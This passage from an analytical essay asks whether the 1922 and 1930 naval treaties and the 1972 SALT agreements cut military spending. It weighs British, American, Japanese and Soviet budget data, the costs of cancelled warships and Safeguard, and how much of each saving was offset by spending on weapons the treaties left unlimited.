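growth in US spending = a + b × (last year's growth in Soviet spending) + d × (treaty)

The treaty term is 0 up to 1972 and 1 afterwards, so d measures how much American spending growth shifted once the agreements were in place. The main findings of the studies above concern b, the reaction to the rival, and neither establish nor rule out a shift at SALT.

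Tsaganea (2011), in *Tension reduction by military power equalization*, covers dates closer to SALT but does not estimate d either. Tsaganea fitted straight lines to inflation-adjusted American and Soviet military spending. The lines crossed in 1971, when the superpowers were making their main decisions on SALT, and a later pair crossed in 1989. The 1971 crossing means that fitted spending was equal, which may help explain why the two states were ready to sign, but it cannot measure the effect of the agreement they signed a year later.

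Even a well-designed test would have little data to work with. Rattinger, in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, called for a thorough study of how the usual statistical methods behave with small samples. Marra's data include only eight fiscal years after the first SALT agreements. A short series can also easily make an equation seem more accurate than it is. With four years of past polls, the opinion-poll model accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in spending growth, but it fits nine coefficients to 21 yearly observations.

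### SALT and civilian spending

A 1986 statistical paper linked SALT to civilian government spending. Using newly available measures of the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles over about two decades, it found no arms race between the two countries. It argued that Soviet forces had grown opportunistically, while American forces had drifted without responding to them. It also argued that the American welfare system had crowded defence out of the federal budget and used up the country's capacity to raise more tax. It estimated that America's "latent strength" was one to five percentage points below the level that would have stopped the Soviet buildup. The SALT agreements appeared to have hastened this process, because non-defence spending rose faster as a share of national output after them.

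If that is right, SALT had a low offset rate, since some of the money went to civilian uses. Many supporters of arms control would welcome this, but the author saw it as a danger to the West. He wanted to move resources back to defence, doubted that a negotiated agreement could restore nuclear parity, and considered strategic missile defence vital.

The evidence linking the rise in non-defence spending to SALT is weak. Such spending can rise as a share of output without a treaty, because of a recession or an earlier promise on pensions. Governments can also fund an increase through taxes or borrowing without changing the military budget. The timing of the increase alone can't show SALT's effect; that requires an estimate of what spending would have been without the treaty.

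### What a better test would compare

Total spending alone is not enough to calculate an offset rate. In each case below, a state's total spending is the same before and after a treaty, and would have stayed level without the treaty or the war.

| What happened | Limited category | Other military spending | Total | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap was above what the state planned to build | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, as there was no gross saving |
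| The state moved the money to other weapons | −30 | +30 | 0 | 1 |
| The state saved the money, but an unrelated war cost 30 | −30 | +30 | 0 | 0 |

Koubi's finding that spending does not stay lower would fit any of these. A limited search for newer work, mainly from 2015 onwards, found no study that measures movement between weapon categories across many treaties. Researchers have tested total budgets, but apparently not offset rates. EPRS describes a shift from launchers to warheads after SALT but does not estimate how much money moved. Official American estimates cover the costs of some individual treaties in more detail, but they do not give an average across treaties.

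A better test would compare spending by category in states that signed and similar states that did not. Suppose a signatory and a similar non-signatory each spend 20 on the limited weapon and 80 on the rest of their forces before the treaty. Five years later, the non-signatory spends 24 and 92, and the signatory spends 8 and 100. The signatory's total has risen from 100 to 108, so comparing only its spending before and after would make the treaty look like a failure.

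If the comparison state shows what the signatory would have done, the gross saving is 16. Other military spending is 8 above the baseline, so the offset rate is 0.5 and the treaty has cut the total by 8. The comparison state would have to face a similar threat and have had a similar budget trend before the treaty. It should not be the signatory's rival, because the treaty might change the rival's spending too. States that negotiated seriously with a rival but failed to agree would be better candidates than states that never tried. The records should also start several years before signature, to catch budgets that changed in advance, and run well past Koubi's three years.

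Research on other causes of military spending offers a way to deal with selection. Blum (2020) studied whether becoming a democracy lowers defence spending, which raises the same problem because whatever makes a country democratic may also change its budget. A standard comparison over time estimated a fall of about 10 per cent relative to GDP. Blum then used the spread of democracy through a country's region to predict whether that country would democratise, reasoning that its own budget decisions did not cause this spread. With this method, the estimated fall doubled to about 20 per cent.

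To isolate the effect of signing a treaty, a study would need an event that made a state more likely to sign but had no other effect on its military spending. Such events are hard to find. For instance, the make-up of the US Senate affects whether a treaty passes, but the same senators also vote on the defence budget.

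## Did the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 save money?

The naval treaties allow some comparisons that studies covering many treaties lack. They limited ships but not armies or air forces, so army and air force budgets give some idea of how military spending would have changed without the treaties. British accounts also separate the cost of building ships from the cost of running the navy.

### What the Washington Conference stopped

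In 1921 the three largest navies planned to add capital ships. The United States was still building the fleet Congress had approved in 1916. Japan had adopted an "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain had announced four ships bigger than the *Hood*, its newest battlecruiser.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap ships that American yards were already building if the other powers would do the same. According to *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930* (DesRosiers, 1966), the powers would abandon all capital-ship programmes, under way or planned, and scrap some older ships. Existing strength would guide the size of each fleet, measured in capital-ship tonnage, and each navy would receive a proportionate allowance of smaller warships.

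The conference dropped that allowance. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, and the other four powers refused. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, had already told his delegation that if they did, it was to keep complete freedom to build cruisers and anti-submarine ships, even "at the cost of complete rupture".

The 1922 treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) lists the carrier limits as 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Navies had few carriers, so these caps left plenty of room to build. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan built *Akagi* and *Kaga* on hulls it had begun as capital ships. Some of the money for cancelled ships therefore went into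 carriers.

### Naval budgets before and after 1922

The table gives cash budgets in millions, by the calendar year in which each fiscal year began. The British figures come from DesRosiers, and the combined American army and navy figures come from the Historical Statistics of the United States. The separate American navy figures are appropriations from the Navy Department's annual reports, so they don't match actual spending exactly. The Japanese figures are mostly estimates that newspapers and diplomats reported. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

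| Year begun | British navy (£) | British army (£) | British air force (£) | US navy ($) | US army and navy ($) | Japanese navy (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 93 | 165 | 21 | 816 | 2,581 | 446 |
| 1921 | 76 | 86 | 14 | 540 | 929 | 499 |
| 1922 | 58 | 50 | 9 | 387 | 680 | 394 |
| 1923 | 54 | 46 | 11 | 340 | 647 | – |
| 1924 | 56 | 44 | 15 | 346 | 591 | – |
| 1925 | 60 | 45 | 16 | 312 | 586 | 220 |
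| 1926 | 57 | 43 | 15 | 356 | 578 | – |
| 1927 | 57 | 44 | 15 | 358 | 656 | – |
| 1928 | 58 | 41 | 16 | 385 | 696 | – |
| 1929 | 56 | 41 | 17 | 370 | 734 | – |
| 1930 | 52 | 40 | 18 | – | 733 | – |
| 1931 | 51 | 39 | 18 | – | 703 | – |
| 1932 | 50 | 36 | 17 | – | 648 | – |
| 1933 | 53 | 38 | 17 | – | 540 | 404 |
| 1934 | 57 | 40 | 18 | – | 711 | – |
| 1935 | 65 | 45 | 28 | – | 914 | 530 |
| 1936 | 81 | 55 | 50 | – | 937 | – |
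| 1937 | – | – | – | – | 1,030 | – |
| 1938 | – | – | – | – | 1,075 | – |

The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922, after they had set their budgets for 1920 and 1921. By then the British naval budget had fallen by £17 million and the American one by about a third. Both countries were dismantling wartime forces and were in recession.

British naval spending kept falling after the 1922 treaty, but so did military spending that no treaty limited. Between 1921 and 1923 the navy's budget fell by 29 per cent, the air force's by 23 per cent and the army's by 46 per cent. The army is an imperfect comparison, because it had grown much more than the navy during the war and had further to shrink. Still, the navy's cut does not stand out, as it should have if the treaty had a large effect.

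The official British cost-of-living index also dropped by nearly a quarter between 1921 and 1923, so the navy's 1921 budget of £76 million was worth about £58 million in 1923 prices. In real terms the budget fell by less than a tenth in those two years, and by 1925 it was back to about its 1921 level. These figures are rough because the index measures the prices of household goods rather than steel and shipyard wages.

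Japan's naval budget had been rising before the conference. A Reuter cable from Tokyo, *Japanese Budget*, put the naval estimates for 1921–22 at 498 million yen, up 52 million on the year before and almost a third of all state spending. Warships Research's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022) reproduces a May 1922 note to the Dutch naval staff that gives 499 million for the same year and 394 million for the next. In July 1925 the Otago Daily Times (1925), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a draft naval budget of 280 million for the following year, an increase of 60 million, which implies a budget of about 220 million at the time. In spring 1925 Britain's naval minister, W. C. Bridgeman, told Parliament that the navy took about 15 per cent of state spending in Japan and about 7 per cent in Britain (Hansard, 1925).

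Japan's naval budget rose until the conference and then more than halved in four years, so a postwar decline already under way can't explain the fall. But the treaty was not the only cause. In November 1921, three months before the signing, ministers had already cut the 1922–23 naval estimate from 479 million yen to 394 million. The finance minister said this cut did not affect the eight-eight programme, though the Dutch naval staff doubted him. The 1923 earthquake, which destroyed much of Tokyo, also created other demands on the budget.

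### What the cancelled ships would have cost

Costing the ships that the treaty cancelled gives a better estimate of the gross saving than comparing budgets before and after.

The most often repeated figure for the United States is the value of the ships it scrapped, not the money it saved. Senator David Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, put that value at about $300 million. The scrapped ships were seven battleships and four battlecruisers under construction, four older battleships of the modern "dreadnought" type, and fifteen still older battleships. Money already spent on them could not be recovered with or without a treaty, so the saving was the cost of finishing the eleven new ships and then running them.

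Running costs were the smaller part of the savings. In the 1920s the eighteen remaining American battleships required a fifth of the navy's personnel and more than $16 million a year in pay. At that rate, crews for eleven more would have cost about $10 million a year, or 3 per cent of the naval appropriation for 1923. Finishing the ships would have cost much more, but only part of that counts as a saving, because Congress would probably never have paid for the full 1916 programme.

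Britain had less to give up. DesRosiers notes that four of the capital ships it agreed to scrap existed only as designs, and that the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had already marked sixteen of the other twenty for disposal. Leopold Amery, who became naval minister in 1922, put the saving at £15 million to £20 million a year, nearly the whole cash fall in the naval budget between 1921 and 1923. Falling prices account for most of that fall, so Amery's saving must be mainly an increase that the treaty prevented. If he was right, the navy would have cost £69 million to £74 million in 1923 without the treaty, about a fifth to a quarter more in real terms than in 1921.

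Parliament might not have agreed to such a rise. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published by The National Interest, reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921 and that conservative newspapers demanded deep cuts in the navy. In February 1922 a government committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a former naval minister, recommended cutting another £21 million from the navy on top of whatever the treaty saved. The Admiralty fought the proposal, and naval spending had fallen by only £22 million in total by 1923. Under such pressure to cut spending, the government might have delayed the four new ships or built only two. If it had paid for half the programme, the treaty's gross saving would have been £7.5 million to £10 million a year.

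Relative to its size, Japan probably had the most expensive plan. Friar Musings' *Naval Treaties* (2026), a personal blog, reports that Nishihara Hajime, the vice-minister of finance, warned that building the eight-eight fleet would take 20 to 30 per cent of the national budget, and running it a similar share. The *Directory and Chronicle* (1921), a commercial reference book, gives a lower figure of 863 million yen in special naval spending up to 1927, or about 108 million a year if spread over eight years. The Auckland Star's *Japanese Navy* (July 1922) reported that dropping part of the construction programme would save 38 million yen in the first year.

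Both 38 million and 108 million yen are far below the fall of about 280 million yen between 1921 and 1925. The treaty would have saved some more by cutting short earlier building programmes and by reducing the number of sailors Japan needed by thousands, once it had scrapped about fourteen capital ships. The rest must have come from economies that Japan could have made without a treaty. On either figure for the programme, though, the treaty saved a sizeable sum for Japan, the signatory that could least afford to continue.

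### The money that went into cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Naval designers everywhere treated these limits as the minimum they should build, and the "treaty cruiser" became the closest thing to a new battleship that a navy could still order in any number. Senator Walsh counted the warships that each power laid down or paid for between the conference and the start of 1929.

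| Power | Ships |
|---|---|
| Japan | 125 |
| France | 119 |
| Italy | 82 |
| Britain | 74 |
| United States | 11 |

Walsh was campaigning for a larger American navy, and his count gives a small submarine the same weight as a 10,000-ton cruiser. Still, the other four powers clearly kept building ships in the categories the treaty did not limit.

According to DesRosiers's breakdown of the British naval budget, construction (dockyard labour, materials and work by private shipyards) cost £14.4 million in 1922–23 and £20.6 million in 1927–28, while the whole budget stayed between £54 million and £60 million. For some of that period the construction money also paid for *Nelson* and *Rodney*, two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain to build, which were both complete by the end of 1927. Eleven treaty cruisers for the Royal Navy and two more for Australia followed between 1927 and 1930.

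Construction spending rose by £6.2 million a year. Amery's gross saving was £15 million to £20 million, so the offset rate is 0.3 to 0.4 and the net saving is £9 million to £14 million. Total British defence spending was about £116 million, so the treaty would have cut it by roughly 8 to 12 per cent. If Parliament would have paid for only half of the cancelled programme, the offset rate is 0.6 to 0.8 and the cut is 1 to 3 per cent. Both offset rates may be too high, because Britain's wartime cruisers were ageing and the Admiralty would have wanted to replace some of them anyway.

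By DesRosiers's count, Japan increased its cruisers from 12 in 1922 to 37 in 1931, its submarines from 24 to 67 and its aircraft carriers from one to five. Japan had authorised a programme of smaller warships in 1920 and suspended much of it during the conference, so the later growth was partly the old plan resumed rather than a clear case of reallocation. The draft budget of 1925 set aside 72 million yen for these smaller warships and only 8 million for other warship construction. Even if all 72 million yen had come from cancelled battleships, the draft total was still 219 million below the budget of 1921–22.

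These programmes alarmed American officers. The General Board, which advised the navy on policy, asked for twelve cruisers in 1923 and sixteen in 1924. Congress approved eight in December 1924, along with money to modernise the oldest battleships. By 1930 the navy had completed only two of the eight.

In 1927 President Coolidge tried to extend the limits to smaller warships at a conference in Geneva. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain, Japan and the United States could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. Britain had argued since 1921 that it needed cruisers both to protect imperial trade and to sail with the battle fleet, and equal totals for the two largest navies left no room for both kinds. After the conference failed, Congress passed a much larger programme in February 1929, for fifteen cruisers and a carrier, with work on five cruisers to begin each year. According to U.S.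 Naval Institute (1938), Congress had approved 23 cruisers in 1924 and 1929 but paid for only 13 of them while the Washington treaty alone was in force. The naval appropriation for 1929 was $15 million lower than the one for 1928.

### The London treaty of 1930

The London treaty limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the three largest navies. According to the Evening Post's *The Naval Treaty* (1930), A. V. Alexander, the British naval minister, told the House of Commons that Britain would not build three of the largest cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, two from its 1928 programme and one from 1929. The United States would complete 15 by 1936 instead of the 23 it had planned, with an option to build three more later. Japan would stay at 12 and not build the further ships that Alexander said had been expected. Britain also retired five old capital ships under the treaty.

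British spending on naval construction fell from £18.9 million in 1929–30 to £15.5 million in 1931–32, a cut of 18 per cent. The rest of the naval budget fell by only 4 per cent, so the savings came where the treaty applied. But any government short of money would probably cut construction first, since it is easier to postpone a ship than to stop paying sailors. The Depression had begun, and between 1929 and 1932 the army, which the treaty did not cover, lost 12 per cent of its budget, while the navy lost 10 per cent. The treaty probably saved Britain less than £3.4 million a year, or 3 per cent of its defence spending, because that figure assumes the treaty caused the whole drop in construction.

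The London treaty made it possible for the United States to spend more on its navy. Nearly all of the country's wartime destroyers and submarines were due for replacement by 1936, and the new limits allowed it a fleet far larger than the one Congress had been funding. In 1930 Senator Walsh proposed a resolution in favour of building almost everything the treaty permitted. It failed, but the treaty's supporters publicly promised to help build the navy up to treaty strength.

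### Congress and the American fleet

From 1922 to 1934 American policy was to stay well below the treaty limits, hoping other countries would do the same. During the Washington treaty's first eight years Congress approved one aircraft carrier, which brought total carrier tonnage to 81,000 out of a permitted 135,000. Even with the emergency shipbuilding programme of 1933, large by the previous decade's standards, the navy had authority to build only about a third of the destroyers and submarines that the treaties allowed. In mid-1939, two and a half years after the limits had expired, the U.S. Naval Institute expected the fleet to stand at 69 per cent of its treaty tonnage, and battleships at 40 per cent, counting only ships young enough to need no replacement.

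The American limits on carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines saved nothing, because Congress funded less than the treaties allowed. The capital-ship limit did make the navy give up ships already under construction, but it cannot explain savings elsewhere. No treaty limited the number of enlisted sailors, yet it fell from 119,205 in 1921 to 85,321 in 1929, and the fleet ran short of fuel for its exercises in 1923.

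Walsh still blamed the treaty. He thought it had "lulled" the country into believing that America should lead the world to disarmament by example, and Congress stopped building ships that the treaty allowed. If he was right, the offset rate for the United States was negative, and the treaty saved more than the price of the battleships. But Congress had also held back on shipbuilding before there was any treaty. In 1911 and 1912 it cut President Taft's battleship programme from two a year to one, while other navies were building as fast as they could.

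### Did the treaties stop a race or move it?

StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, an unsourced briefing, argues that the treaties stopped an arms race. It projects the building plans of 1921 forward to 1926, which gives the United States 27 modern capital ships, Japan 24 and Britain 18. It argues that Britain would have had to build more to keep its position, the other two would have responded, and Japan would have run out of money first. According to The National Interest, British ministers warned that without an agreement they would fall behind the Americans unless they accepted "overwhelming expenditure".

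The projection assumes that legislatures would have paid for every planned ship, which is doubtful for Britain and very doubtful for the United States. The assumption is more plausible for Japan, where the naval budget was rising and already made up a third of state spending. If Japan had kept building, Britain and the United States would have found it harder to stop, so their baselines partly depend on Japan's.

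The naval race moved from battleships to cruisers, but the cruiser race was cheaper. The claim that the race only moved is based on Walsh's list of 400 foreign ships against 11 American ones. Britain spent about £6 million a year more on construction in the late 1920s than in 1922, but even the pessimistic estimate of its saving on capital ships is £7.5 million. Japan spent less than half as much on its navy in 1925 as in 1921, although it was still building cruisers faster than any other country.

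Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, offers a reason to give the treaties less credit under either reading. Her cases include the Washington and London treaties, and she argues that negotiating arms limits does not by itself improve relations between states. In the foreword, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute that published the study, argues that agreements become possible after hostility eases and the drive for arms moderates. This fits British and American budgets, which were falling before the Washington conference, but not Japanese budgets. In 1921 Japan and the United States were rivals in the Pacific, and each was building against the other.

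### After the limits lapsed

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty system (Wright 2021). The limits on numbers ended two years later, on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that year, but it did not limit how many ships each could have.

Most of the documented increase in spending came before the limits ended. Japan's naval budget rose from 404 million yen in 1933 to 530 million in 1935. Warship construction rose from 78 million to 176 million, accounting for more than three-quarters of the increase. American spending on the army and navy together rose by 69 per cent between 1933 and 1935, but by only 15 per cent in the two years after 1936. The American increase began partly as a way to create jobs. In 1933 President Roosevelt used $238 million of unemployment relief money to build 32 warships. Congress had previously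 ignored the treaty limits, but the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 made them a target by authorising a navy of full treaty size.

Britain's naval budget rose by 61 per cent between 1932 and 1936, although the treaty limits did not expire until the end of 1936.

The fiscal year ran from April to March, so the treaties covered nine months of that final year. The air force, which no treaty had limited, nearly tripled its budget over the same period, and the army's grew by 52 per cent. Those two services received 63 per cent of the £83 million that Britain added to its yearly defence spending. The lapse of naval limits can't have caused those increases. Germany was rearming, Italy had invaded Ethiopia, and Japan had taken Manchuria.

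The limits had also loosened before they ended. Other signatories invoked the clause in the London treaty that let a threatened power exceed its caps, which entitled the United States to another 20,270 tons of cruisers and 40,550 tons of destroyers. By 1939 Congress had provided for most of the extra cruisers but none of the extra destroyers.

The treaties' lapse mattered most for battleships, because the pause in building them had lasted until the last day of 1936. Congress funded two in its 1937 appropriations and was considering two more in 1938. It did not authorise a fleet larger than the treaties had allowed until May 1938. The new limit was about 23 per cent higher, and 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against it. Japan laid down two large carriers in 1937 and 1938 that were designed without regard to treaty limits.

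After 1936, the effect of the treaties' lapse on naval spending is hard to separate from that of the approach of war, because Japan left the treaties for the same reasons that its neighbours feared it. Some of the spending also went to construction that the treaties had postponed. By 1938 thirteen American battleships had reached the age at which the old treaties allowed replacement, and Congress had yet to provide for nine of the replacements, a total of 315,000 tons.

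## What happened to defence budgets after SALT?

The naval treaties made governments give up ships that they were already building, so naval accounts show the prices of the cancelled ships. The SALT agreements of 1972 mostly prevented weapons that nobody had ordered yet. They limited missile defences, which the United States had begun building at two sites, and the number of missile launchers that each superpower could add later. Any American saving should appear first in the missile-defence budget, then in the wider budget for strategic forces, and last in military spending as a whole.

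### What the agreements covered

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. One of them, the ABM Treaty, had no end date and barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. According to *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, from the National Academies Press, it let each side defend two areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. Neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Research within those limits remained legal.

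The Interim Agreement lasted five years and froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and tubes on submarines. Either country could still put a more accurate missile, or one with more warheads, into an existing silo, and could replace an old submarine with a new one. The agreement did not cover bombers or cruise missiles.

American negotiators also tried to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. Both sides accepted a ban on significantly enlarging silos, but the Soviet delegation rejected an American proposal to define heavy missiles as those larger than 79 cubic metres. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), written to oppose the second SALT treaty, reports that in 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-11 missile with the SS-19, which was more than 60 per cent larger. The launcher freeze did not stop Soviet spending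 on a new generation of missiles.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

The United States had studied missile defence since the mid-1950s and repeatedly declined to build it. President Eisenhower refused to put the first system into production because a large attack would have overwhelmed it. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a limited system, Sentinel, to protect cities against a small Chinese attack. Nixon replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, which used radars, computers and nuclear-armed interceptors mainly to protect missile silos and bomber bases. The Senate approved the first phase that August by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

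*Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the expected total cost of Safeguard, including operations, at $10.3 billion. The United States had spent nearly $6 billion when the only completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975. If it would otherwise have finished the system at the expected price, the treaty saved about $4.3 billion. In 1996 prices, the expected total was $43.2 billion and spending was $21.5 billion, a saving of $21.7 billion. Brookings' *Top Ten Least Accountable Nuclear Weapons Programs* gives a similar figure for spending from 1969 to 1978, $21.3 billion.

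The $4.3 billion saving, spread over eight years, was about $0.5 billion a year. The United States was spending more than $70 billion a year on defence, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of the total. Verification offset little of the saving because each side relied on its own reconnaissance satellites.

Congress might have stopped Safeguard without a treaty. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) records that in February 1976, four months after the site opened, Congress voted to remove its interceptors and keep only a radar for early warning. The treaty allowed the United States to keep the interceptors. Brookings' *A Sure Fire Missile Defense System* attributes the closure to running costs that greatly exceeded the limited benefit.

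It is unclear from that decision what would have happened without the treaty. The Pentagon judged that a single site had little military use, and the treaty was the reason there was only one. A network of sites might have been harder to cancel. On the other hand, the United States had spent heavily on a nationwide defence against bombers in the 1950s, then stopped in the early 1960s and dismantled most of it once Soviet missiles could destroy it, though no treaty required this. If Congress would have abandoned Safeguard in 1976 even without the treaty, the treaty saved only what the Army would have spent on the other sites up to then.

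The saving would be much larger if the alternative was a race in missile defence. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued in 1967 that a system able to protect cities from a full Soviet attack would be very expensive and would only speed up the arms race, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with extra warheads. Suppose that stopping one more warhead costs three times as much as building one. If each side adds a warhead at a cost of 1, each must also spend 3 to restore its protection. Each has then spent 4, and neither is safer. If neither side builds defences, neither has to spend anything to defeat them.

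This race is hard to use as the baseline because neither government had committed itself to it. McNamara's own administration chose a limited system, and Nixon's officials also concluded that the available technology could not protect the population from a heavy attack. An all-out race in missile defence was possible, but it seems more likely that, without SALT, the United States would have built a few more Safeguard sites.

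Spending on missile defence continued after the treaty. Both countries did significant research in the 1970s, and American researchers concentrated on defending silos, which is easier than defending cities because each site covers only a small area. Brookings counts $51 billion of American spending on missile defence from 1983 onwards, while the treaty was still in force, which is more than twice its estimate for Safeguard. Part of that went to defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The spending was not a reallocation of the money freed in 1972, as it began more than a decade later, when President Reagan launched a new programme intended to make nuclear missiles obsolete.

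The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, counts 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the amended treaty had allowed at a single site. The limit on numbers therefore had not held American spending down, though the ban on defending the whole country may have.

### Spending on strategic forces

Strategic spending was falling long before SALT. *Memorandum from Johnson to Bundy, June 21* gave the White House budget figures for strategic weapons of $9.0 billion in 1962, $8.5 billion in 1963 and $7.4 billion in 1964. In a Defense Department planning paper, the secretary then recommended $6.4 billion for fiscal 1966, falling to $4.5 billion in 1971. The paper may define strategic forces more broadly than Johnson did, and the later figures are plans rather than actual spending, but the direction is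 clear. The most likely explanation is that the United States had bought most of its first large missile force by the mid-1960s.

The same paper shows how much a baseline can depend on whose plan an analyst picks. The armed services asked for $50.5 billion for the five years from 1967 to 1971, and the secretary recommended $27.3 billion. That $23.2 billion cut, made without any treaty, is more than five times what was left to spend on Safeguard in 1972.

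The shift from launchers to warheads that EPRS traces to SALT began earlier on the American side. When Soviet engineers started building missile defences around Moscow, McNamara argued that the best answer was the Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, each carrying several warheads that could hit separate targets. Both were in development by 1966, three years before the SALT talks opened, so much of their cost belongs in the baseline.

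The ABM Treaty should have saved money on extra warheads, because it limited the Soviet defences they were meant to overwhelm, but the United States kept deploying them. In *The Cost Argument and SALT II*, Schlafly, an American conservative who opposed SALT, complained that the country built 550 Minuteman III missiles without increasing its total, because it scrapped an older missile for each. But each new missile carried three warheads, so the force could hit many more targets from the same number of silos.

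Extra warheads also cost less than their number suggests. In Johnson's figures for 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the warheads, accounted for $0.5 billion out of $9.5 billion, or about 5 per cent. Most of the money went on missiles, aircraft, submarines and the people who operated them. Doubling the warheads on an existing missile would therefore cost much less than doubling the missiles. Designing a new missile to carry them, however, means paying for development again.

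Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told senators that the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, two large programmes that the 1972 agreements did not restrict, had to continue under SALT. By 1981 Congress was buying the Trident submarines and their first missile and had paid for early work on a second. But the Trident boats were to replace all the Polaris submarines and eventually the Poseidon ones, which would have needed replacing as they aged with or without a treaty.

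SALT I did not limit bombers, but the B-1 bomber's prospects still changed with the president. Carter cancelled it in 1977 and chose to arm existing B-52s with cruise missiles, which SALT I also did not limit. Reagan later revived the B-1. If money simply flowed to whatever remained legal, the B-1 should have done well under Carter too.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Resources for Defense*, published in January 1981, projected in billions of 1982 dollars the cost of carrying out the programmes that Congress had already approved.

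| Fiscal year | Strategic forces | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 15.6 | 174.4 | 190.0 |
| 1982 | 18.1 | 178.0 | 196.1 |
| 1983 | 24.9 | 177.2 | 202.1 |
| 1984 | 29.1 | 177.4 | 206.5 |
| 1985 | 30.9 | 175.9 | 206.8 |
| 1986 | 28.3 | 171.1 | 199.4 |

Plans made before Reagan's first budget would have raised strategic spending by about 80 per cent in five years while the rest of the defence budget shrank slightly. Both superpowers were then broadly keeping to SALT's launcher limits. Money was moving into the kinds of weapons SALT regulated because the treaty limits on launchers did not cap the price of replacing old missiles, submarines and bombers. The new programmes included the MX, a larger and more accurate land-based missile, and early work on another bomber.

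### Vietnam and the total

Real defence purchases were already falling when Nixon signed the agreements, and most of that fall coincided with the withdrawal from Vietnam. American troops began leaving in 1969, and the last combat troops left in March 1973. At its height, the war cost more than $20 billion a year, about forty times the yearly saving from stopping Safeguard.

SALT could not have changed total defence spending much, because strategic forces took only 8 per cent of the budget in the Congressional Budget Office's figures for 1981. If SALT had cut strategic spending by a fifth, which nothing in the record suggests, the total would have fallen by only 1.6 per cent. Schlafly made this point against the treaty's supporters, calling cost a "phony argument" because strategic weapons were the smallest part of the budget. She was right that the share was small in 1981, but it would have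 reached 14 per cent by 1986 under plans Congress had already approved, so her argument was weaker for the decade that SALT II was meant to govern.

Separating the effect of SALT from that of Vietnam would require removing war costs from each year's budget and comparing spending on strategic forces with the rest. If SALT saved money, strategic spending would have fallen relative to the rest after 1972. The comparison would have to start well before the treaty, because strategic budgets had been shrinking since 1962, even while the war was pushing total spending up.

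By 1981 the politics had reversed in favour of higher defence spending. Congress had approved a substantial real increase for that fiscal year, and the Congressional Budget Office described a consensus for further increases. The Senate had not approved SALT II. Ostrom and Marra found that American budgets after 1978 responded to estimates of Soviet spending.

### Soviet spending and Soviet warheads

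The CIA estimated Soviet defence spending by counting forces and working out what they would cost. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, mostly because it had raised its estimate of what Soviet weapons cost in roubles. The revision was therefore not evidence of a sudden buildup under SALT. In 1983 the agency concluded that spending had grown more slowly since the mid-1970s than it had previously reported, and that weapons purchases had barely grown.

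If the 1983 revision was right, Soviet weapons purchases levelled off a few years after SALT I. That timing is consistent with the agreements having saved money, but equally consistent with the effects of the slowdown in the Soviet economy.

Warhead counts are a poor guide to military spending. The American stockpile was shrinking in 1981, even though Congress had approved plans for a steep rise in strategic spending. Dodge, citing estimates by Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, puts the Soviet stockpile at about 15,000 in 1972 and more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the American stockpile declined from about 28,000. These totals include short-range weapons, which SALT did not cover.

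Critics of SALT argue, as General Detinov did, that the ABM Treaty helped to pay for the Soviet buildup. The analyst David Yost, whom Dodge quotes, adds that the treaty spared the Soviet Union a costly competition in a field where American technology was better. The argument is plausible and, if correct, implies a high offset rate on the Soviet side.

But critics also argue that Soviet spending did not depend on what the United States did. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon that attributed the size of the Soviet buildup mainly to the needs of the country's arms industry, whose managers wanted steady production. If factories would have kept producing missiles anyway, the money the treaty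 freed made little difference to how many they built. The SS-19 supports this explanation, because a missile that entered service in 1974 must have been in development well before the treaty.

Both claims could be partly true if industrial habit set the pace and the treaty made that pace easier to afford. Showing this would require evidence that Soviet planners had set aside money for a nationwide missile defence and then moved it. Air defence spending would be one place to look, because the treaty did not limit it and the Soviet Union kept adding new and improved anti-aircraft missiles until it had more than 10,000 interceptors. But this build-up had been continuous since before SALT, so it is weak evidence of a transfer.

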